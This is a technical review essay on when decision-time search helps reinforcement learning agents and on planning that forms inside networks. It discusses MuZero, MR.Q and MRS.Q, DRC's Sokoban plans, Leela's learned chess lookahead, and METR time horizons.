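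The last column matches the order of the tasks by points lost better, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of MuZero's tree in training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, and then tested the policy network without search. The column shows how closely the score on each task tracked the depth.

This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring lookahead depth with an agent's own learned values. The measure is imperfect because a deeper tree during training can improve the training targets and data as well as the choice of move. It also comes from only eight tasks, and a high correlation does not mean a large effect. Trees two steps deep were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go.

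### More simulations and better models

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a larger search budget at evaluation, on every task except Go. With up to 625 simulations per move, scores improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman. The median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget, possibly because errors in the learned model added up along longer paths.

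A perfect model removed that problem but did not make search much more useful. When the agents searched with the real simulator, budgets of 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. Some of that gain came from extra information, because the simulator tracks how long the ghosts will remain edible, which the agent cannot see on the screen.

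The choice of search method mattered far more. Replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search made scores fall sharply, even with the real simulator. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and it ignores the policy network. In Sokoban, five simulations let the agent try each of the five actions once and then take the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy network without search.

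One step of lookahead would be enough if the values were correct, so the failure must come from the value network. It had learned mainly from states that a good policy visits, so its estimates for other states could be badly wrong. Breadth-first search examined those other states and chose whichever had the most inflated value. MuZero's usual search avoids much of this problem because the policy network steers it away from unlikely moves.

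### A search that fails with perfect values

Search can also fail when both the model and the values are perfect. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of states. In each state, one of A actions moves the agent forward, and the others trap it in a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

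Suppose that the agent draws m random sequences of n actions, uses the model to see where each one leads, and picks the sequence with the highest value. Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences avoids the dead end. A single draw therefore misses it with probability 1 − 1/Aⁿ, and the chance that at least one of the m draws finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 uniformly random draws, the chance that at least one draw matches the single successful sequence is about 0.63 for sequences of 3 actions, 0.01 for 5 and 10⁻⁷ for 10. If every draw ends in a dead end, all the draws have a value of zero and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

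The formula does not include the length of the chain, so the agent has the same chance of finding a good ten-step sequence whether the reward is 20 steps away or 20 million. Only its search depth matters, and here a deeper search is worse. With n = 1 the agent is almost certain to try the right action, and the perfect value function then identifies it.

Practical planners do not rely on uniform random draws. If a policy network picked the right action 90% of the time, about a third of the ten-step sequences drawn from it would be entirely correct, so a couple of dozen draws would almost always include a correct sequence. But a policy that accurate would already perform well without search.

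### The same search in two agents

In each round, TD-MPC2 considers 512 three-action sequences, 24 based on its policy network and the rest drawn at random. It keeps the 64 with the highest scores and uses them to choose where to draw the next random sequences, giving more weight to the better ones. After the sixth round, it acts on one of the best sequences.

MR.Q has a network and training objectives similar to TD-MPC2's, but it normally acts from its policy network. Because of this similarity, Chang and colleagues could add TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. They trained the agents for a million environment steps. In both cases the change affected both the data the agent collected and how it acted at evaluation. The value targets always came from the policy network.

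Search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 DMControl tasks and made MR.Q worse on all 12. It made each agent worse on four of five Gym tasks.

Model error does not explain why search helped TD-MPC2 and hurt MR.Q. On a humanoid standing task, TD-MPC2's estimates of the return from a planned sequence of actions were off by about 41 on average, compared with 4 for MR.Q. Yet search raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757, on a scale that goes up to 1,000.

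Chang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the data and the value targets. When an agent learns the value of an action, it adds the reward to the estimated value of what its *policy network* would do next:

Q(state, action) ≈ reward + γ × Q(next state, policy's action)

If search chooses the actions in the real task, the data may contain few examples of the actions the policy prefers. The estimated values of those actions can then be too high, and the agent has little experience to correct them with. Using search to compute the targets too would remove the mismatch, but would take 256 searches per update with the usual settings.

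This explanation was tested by resetting the simulator to recorded states, letting each trained agent play on from there, and comparing the actual returns with its estimates. Adding search made MR.Q overestimate on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, a walking task from Gym and the only one of the 17 tasks where search helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its values were still much too high on the five or so tasks where it did better without search.

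### Ten value functions

Their remedy is an agent called MRS.Q, which adds search to MR.Q and trains ten value networks instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates, both in its training targets and at the end of each planned sequence, so the value it uses is too high only if all ten estimates are too high.

The lowest estimate is also usually below the true value. If the ten errors were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest would be about 1.5 too low on average. But the networks' estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions, so using the lowest estimate reduces the estimated value of those actions most, and the search tends to avoid them.

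The table gives average scores. Gym scores are scaled so that a standard model-free algorithm scores 1, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without detailed hands.

| Agent | Search | Gym | DMControl | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
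| MR.Q with search | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding unmodified search to MR.Q more than halved its score on Gym but improved its score on the humanoid with hands. MRS.Q recovered the whole loss on Gym. With only two value networks, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, while increasing the number of networks from ten to 20 made little difference. These tests strongly support the explanation that overestimated values caused the loss.

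These results are weaker evidence about whether the tasks demand search. On Gym, MRS.Q scored higher than the original MR.Q, but their confidence intervals overlapped, and on DMControl it did slightly worse. It clearly did better on HumanoidBench, but there MRS.Q chose an action at every simulator step and MR.Q at every second step. This probably did not put MR.Q at a disadvantage, since Chang and colleagues had found that it did slightly better when acting every second step. MRS.Q also changed a few training settings, and the score comparison does not include a version of MR.Q with ten value networks and no search, so some of the gain may come from better value estimates alone.

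Search also made training much slower. On one Gym task, MR.Q took 10 hours to train, or 16 with ten value networks, while MRS.Q took 53.

The test did not vary any of the horizons, and the discount factor was 0.99 and the search depth three steps throughout. On DMControl, where each action lasts two simulator steps, a plan covered six of an episode's 1,000 simulator steps. The gains and losses therefore show the effect of a very short search when a learned value function estimates the return beyond it, and provide little evidence about the benefits of looking far ahead.

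### Search when acting or during training

Alver and Precup compare decision-time planning with background planning, so both of their agents use a model. They begin with simple versions that store everything in tables. The decision-time planner simulates taking each action and then following a fixed policy, and picks the action with the best result, which improves the policy by one step. The background planner uses the model to update its values until they stop changing, so its policy is optimal for the model.

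In the model, the background policy always does at least as well as the policy from the more modest decision-time improvement. The same is true in the real task if the two policies rank in the same order there, but if the order is reversed, the decision-time policy does at least as well.

Alver and Precup compared decision-time planning with background planning in a small grid world, using ten hand-made models. The first model put the goal in the wrong place, and each later model put it closer to the correct location. Decision-time planning did better with the first five models, and background planning did better with the last five.

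They also made predictions for neural versions of both planners. In these versions, decision-time planning searches a little way ahead and then uses learned values, which come only from real experience. Background planning also trains its values on simulated experience, which may be wrong.

| Setting | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, model learned during the task | Decision-time planning leads while the model is poor, background planning once it is good | As predicted |
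| Tables, goal moves partway through | The same pattern repeats after the change | As predicted |
| Neural networks, one task | Background planning has more trouble reaching the best performance | As predicted; more simulated experience made learning slower or stopped it |
| Neural networks, new tasks after training | Background planning adapts more slowly, and decision-time planning does better immediately | As predicted |

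One version of the background agent learned only from real experience, which made it model-free in practice, and it avoided the harm from simulated data. The decision-time planner's lead over the other versions came at least partly from learning from better data, so the third result does not show that the tasks required search.

The last result is better evidence for decision-time search. On layouts the agents had not trained on, the decision-time planner did significantly better than the background planner at every level of difficulty. It could work out a response as it acted, while the background planner had to rely on what it had already learned.

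Hamrick and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested it on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but the score fell sharply beyond that. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the agent still did much worse than one trained directly on the test mazes. Both studies varied how familiar the task was, not how long it was.

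### Looking further ahead in the same task

Alver and Precup varied search depth by running their neural decision-time planner's model for 1, 5 or 15 steps during search. Performance got slightly worse as the number of steps rose, which they attribute to accumulating model errors.

The sweep in *HaM-World* supports the same conclusion. Raising the search depth beyond the range of 6 to 14 steps, while keeping the other horizons fixed, lowered returns on three of four control tasks. The agents had trained for just 100,000 steps, so their value estimates were probably still poor. If the model had been exact and the search perfect, looking further ahead should have helped to make up for those poor estimates.

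But the model made errors, which grew two- to fourfold between 3 and 7 predicted steps on each of the four tasks. At 3 and 5 steps, the model predicted better than TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 on every task, but at 20 steps it was not the best on any.

A deeper search is also harder. HaM-World's planner normally considers 128 action sequences per round. If that number stayed the same during the sweep, the planner had only as many samples for sequences of 20 actions as for sequences of 6. The chain calculation shows why this could lower the score even with a perfect model. A fall in performance at greater depth therefore doesn't show that the later rewards were irrelevant to the decision.

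### Moving the goal further away

Testing whether longer tasks favour search requires varying both the length of the task and the use of search. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of its tests. Its agent, HIJP, takes images of its current situation and the goal, and predicts an action that leads towards the goal. A learned model predicts the resulting state, and HIJP predicts the next action from there. After planning five steps this way, it carries them out and starts again. HIJP uses a model but does not search, because it never compares alternative futures.

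In the test, they kept the trained networks and replaced this procedure with a search that generates many action sequences and repeatedly refines the best ones. Each goal was a state that a recorded run had reached 10, 25, 50 or 75 steps after the starting point. The tasks were moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), pushing an object into position (PushT) and moving a cube with a robot arm. The table gives the percentage success rates, first without search and then with it.

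| Distance to goal | Time limit | Reacher | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 48 / 40 | 90 / 78 | 98 / 96 |
| 25 | 50 | 92 / 70 | 80 / 74 | 96 / 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 92 / 98 | 66 / 44 | 96 / 58 |
| 75 | 100 | 94 / 94 | 42 / 24 | 96 / 76 |

Search did not become more useful as the distance to the goal increased. Averaged over the three tasks, the agent without search led by 7 points at a distance of 10, 15 at 25, 18 at 50 and 13 at 75. Search led only once, on Reacher at a distance of 50, by three attempts out of 50.

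The distance in the table is only an upper limit on solution depth, because the recorded run may not have taken the shortest route. The Reacher recordings came from nearly random movements, which can end up close to where they started after 75 steps. This may be one reason why success on Reacher was lowest for the goals listed as nearest. Another possible reason is that the time limit increased with distance. PushT is more informative because its recordings came from an expert, and success on it fell steadily with distance, both with and without search.

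Only the last two rows have the same time limit. From the first of these to the second, the lead of the agent without search narrowed from 22 points to 18 on PushT and from 38 to 20 on the cube task, and search lost its small advantage on Reacher. Two distances are too few to establish a trend.

The test may also be unfair to search, because Du and colleagues trained the networks to support HIJP's way of choosing actions. LeWM, a separate agent, is a useful check because it trains its own networks and searches when it acts. On PushT, it solved 78%, 88%, 58% and 12% of tasks at four increasing distances. It beat HIJP at a distance of 25 but fell furthest behind at 75, where HIJP solved 42%.

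## Search that forms inside networks

Switching off a planner removes the search that engineers built into an agent. The remaining network may still search internally, and an experimenter would then wrongly count it as an agent without search. Hubinger and colleagues gave a general reason to expect networks that search internally.

### Why training might produce a network that searches

The work of finding good behaviour can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate behaviours. Some of this work happens during training, which tunes the network until its immediate responses are good. But training can also produce a network that does part of the work itself in each new situation. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require such a network, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

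Suppose a task comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits of work to spend. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching when it acts, and training divides what is left among the N versions. The total work that goes into each version is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The last term isn't divided by N because the network can direct its whole search at the version it faces. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two versions, the best x is 1, so nearly all the work should happen in training. With 100 versions, the best x is 50. With 200 or more, training should go entirely toward the search procedure.

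Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that nothing learned on one version helps with another, whereas a rule such as "don't push a box into an unmarked corner" helps on every Sokoban level. Still, the model shows that the argument relies on a task's variety, which N measures. Episode length doesn't appear in the formula.

A second argument, about compression, does depend on length. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of responses. The paper's example is a network that receives a picture or description of a single maze and has to output the path through it. Storing the path takes up to 1,000 bits for a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions and up to 10,000 bits for one with 10,000, but a general procedure for solving mazes stays the same size. Training on one long maze might therefore produce a network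 that can solve any maze.

This works only if the turns follow no simple rule. A short rule is enough to solve a long corridor or ten-disk Hanoi. The network's input must also contain the information needed for the search. In the combination lock of Park and colleagues, nothing in the agent's input reveals the right actions, so a search procedure would have no information to use.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour stored responses over search, and memory to make search easier by letting a network save intermediate results. Search may be hard to learn because training changes a network in small steps. If a partial search procedure is no better than none, training might never reach a complete one.

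They see chess as a task with enough variety. They argue that a plain DQN agent, if it could be trained to play chess well, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A footnote adds "assuming reasonable computational constraints", since a network of unlimited size could store the best move for every position. One reply is that even a realistic network, if it is large and trains for long enough, might play well using many heuristics. On this view, the internal search in a small network might disappear in a bigger one.

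For some tasks that reply looks wrong. One example is a ten-turn game that starts with a random string. On each turn the player adds an A or a B to the string, and the computer replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string that nobody knows how to predict without calculating it. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with a 1. Guessing wins half the time. Calculating both options on the last turn wins 75% of the time, and calculating every sequence for the last three turns wins 99.6%. Heuristics seem useless here, but three steps of lookahead are almost always enough, even if the game lasts a million turns.

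### A Sokoban agent with no planner

Few real tasks are as unpredictable as a hash. Sokoban is a more natural test, because its levels vary endlessly and a single bad push can make one unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent to play it without a model of the game or a search procedure. The agent's network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and passes information between neighbouring squares. The best all-round version has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move.

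After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen. I2A, an agent whose network receives simulated futures from a model, solved 84%. After 20 million steps, DRC had solved 80% and I2A 21%. A ResNet, an ordinary image-processing network, had solved 14% at that point but eventually reached 96%, so most of its early disadvantage came from learning slowly.

Guez and colleagues then tested whether extra computation before moving helped DRC. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, which didn't keep its numbers in a grid, did not improve with the extra steps.

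The difficulty labels record which levels earlier networks failed to solve, whatever the reason, and are not directly based on length. A level is medium if a weaker DRC agent failed it ten times, and hard if a stronger agent, trained on easy and medium levels, also failed it ten times.

Built-in search still solved more of the hard levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of them in 10 hours of computing, while a larger DRC network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The comparison doesn't show which would solve more in equal time.

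### Plans inside the network

A benefit from extra thinking suggests planning but doesn't prove it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for plans inside DRC using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

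Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. It predicted far more accurately than a probe that used the same square of the board directly, which suggests that the network had already computed where the boxes would go. Together, the predictions for all the squares traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept running. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

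To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Random edits of a similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

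These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on standard hard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended about half the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the edit as a success if any worked.

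*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the network builds its plans. The network stores 96 maps of the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In some of these, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. When the researchers erased what the 59 maps carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

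The network's connections build a plan roughly as follows:

1. They start short stretches of path beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. They extend each stretch a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They continue in a straight line where possible.
3. At a wall or another obstacle, they put in a negative value. The connections that extend paths also carry this value back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route take over.
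4. If two routes for the same box conflict, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

To test the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes and cut the connections through which the routes weaken each other. Both routes then stayed active.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues counted a network as searching only if it generates several plans, estimates the value of each and chooses the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't do this, because they couldn't find where it stored the value of a plan. The 2025 paper treats the strength of a path in the maps as a kind of value and calls the network a mesa-optimizer.

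But that strength does not reflect the length of the path, even though the agent loses 0.1 reward for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one connects a box to a target first, and the researchers could make it take the longer one. So the competition between routes depends more on which connects first than on which scores higher. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches using an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether the strength of a path counts as such an objective. If decision-time search only means comparing possible futures when an action is due, DRC arguably does it. The learned value also differs from the training reward, though here the difference is harmless.

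### What the extra thinking is for

In the 2024 experiments, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and going beyond 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit. The shortest solutions were longer, on average, for levels that needed more thinking, which seems to support solution depth as a measure of the need for search. But a longer Sokoban solution probably also has more pushes that could go wrong, and the experiment did not vary solution length and the number of risky pushes separately.

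The agent solved some levels only when it had extra thinking steps. Without them, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, which could block the others. Six thinking steps prevented this mistake.

The agent also learns to give itself more time to plan. Sometimes it walks in a circle before touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, before the plan is ready, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the agent plan for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers made a version of the agent that lost less reward by standing still than by moving, it replaced much of the walking with standing still.

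The amount of thinking DRC needed to solve a level did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. This suggests that DRC works differently from A*, and that the effort a level requires from one kind of search may be a poor guide to the effort it requires from another.

Long levels with few choices help to separate the effect of path length from the difficulty of comparing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network so that it could play on boards of any size, then tested it on zig-zag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it had to think. A corridor offers almost nothing to choose between, so the failure had little to do with comparing routes. A likely cause is that the network struggled to hold long paths together. In the 2025 paper, making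 the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong helped it to do this, and it then solved a 40-by-40 level.

DRC needs more computation for longer paths, because each pass through the network extends a path by only a few squares. But the agent continues to plan as it moves, so an unfinished plan is dangerous mainly when the next push can't be undone. On a long walk with no such pushes, the agent can set off before it has worked out the whole route.

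### Chess without a search tree

Chess allows a more direct look at the remark about DQN. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the value of each legal move in a position. The network plays the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorized positions can't explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

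They also ran a tournament that included two engines based on AlphaZero's design, AlphaZero itself and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their usual tree search. (Tournament ratings are on a different scale from ratings against humans.)

| Player | Built-in search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
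| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | one move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, complete | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

A value network chooses a move by scoring the position that each possible move leads to. This single step of lookahead raised Leela's rating by 126 points and AlphaZero's by 215. Full search raised them by another 440 and 478. Leela's policy network is therefore rated 566 points below the complete engine and would score about 4% of the available points against it on average.

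Search therefore still makes a large difference to strong chess programs, even though a network can beat nearly all humans without it. Making the network bigger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the rating by 234 points, and doubling the size again added 40.

These results support part of the reply to Hubinger and colleagues, since a network without a built-in tree search can play chess very well. They don't settle the dispute, partly because all these networks learned from search. Ruoss and colleagues labeled 15.3 billion moves with Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. AlphaZero and Leela train their policy networks to match the results of their own tree searches. A DQN agent would have to learn from its own games without this help.

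The other reason is that nobody can tell from a rating what happens inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They found three signs that it looks ahead to the third move of the solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply:

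- They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly altered position. The square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.
- Some parts of the network carry information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Blocking this one link had an outsized effect on the probability that the network gave to the right move.
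- A probe could predict the third move from the network's internal numbers.

The experiments followed a single line of play, so they didn't show whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that it considers more than one. Cruz also found that the network handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

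A network that plays well without a search tree may still be looking ahead, and its heuristics may include something like a short search. It is unclear how much of the network's strength comes from this lookahead.

### Right answers that the network drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that lookahead inside a network doesn't guarantee the right move. They worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first after an earlier layer but not after the last one.

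The network showed all three signs of lookahead on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. It seems to go wrong because it prefers safe play, a preference that grows stronger in the later layers. Most solutions (87%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal numbers away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

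In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move its policy chose. One step of built-in search using those values would therefore have rejected the chosen move almost every time. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those took only two moves. Built-in search can evidently be useful even when a network already looks ahead and the solution is short, because the network's chosen move may not reflect the result of its lookahead.

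### Human working time as a horizon

Nobody can count the states or moves in most of the work that people give to language models, so METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at these figures. METR has 228 software tasks and typically asks about four engineers to attempt each one. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks without usable measurements. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

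log(p / (1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes. The chance is 50% when log₂ t = α/β, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Each doubling of human time multiplies the model's odds of success by e^(−β). The formula does not include the time the model takes.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models, and the curve predicted results on held-out tasks better. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

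Human time also predicts success much less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the two correlate only weakly on questions about videos. This may be because a few hard decisions can take as long as many easy ones, but only the hard ones are likely to require much search.

Language models can also search in the text they write before answering. A model can list options, try one, and go back to another if it fails. Without written steps, any lookahead has to fit into the fixed number of layers that the network runs for each word, much as Leela's has to fit into 15. Written reasoning gives the network the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search.

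Measuring a model's time horizon on the same tasks with and without written reasoning would show how much its success depends on the writing. The difference would reflect more than search, because writing also helps a model do arithmetic and keep track of what it has done. An agent that uses tools can also reread its earlier actions and their results, so it would keep some of its memory even without written reasoning.

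### What "model-free" leaves out

DRC is a model-free agent by any normal use of the term, yet its network contains plans that reach 50 steps ahead. It also plays Sokoban better than MuZero, according to a comparison that *Interpreting Emergent Planning* cites. A table that sorts agents by whether they have a built-in planner would make this result look like a win for acting without planning.

Experiments that remove search from a single agent have a milder version of the same problem. When Hamrick and colleagues removed MuZero's tree search at evaluation, its Sokoban score dropped. The drop measures how much the tree search added to the trained policy network. It doesn't measure how much lookahead Sokoban requires, because the network may do some lookahead itself, and we can't tell from its score whether it does.

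Giving an agent extra thinking steps is an easy check for internal search, but it works only on networks that carry their internal state from one step to the next. A ResNet gives the same output every time it receives the same board. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found plans inside a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and editing those plans changed what the agent did. Detecting such plans requires task-specific probes and edits, which most comparisons of agents don't include.

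Search that forms inside networks matters especially for comparisons across task lengths. If longer tasks require more search, training on them may also lead model-free networks to develop more of it. The gap between agents with and without a built-in planner could then stay the same or shrink as tasks get longer. An experimenter who saw no growing gap might conclude that length doesn't matter, even though both agents were searching more on longer tasks.
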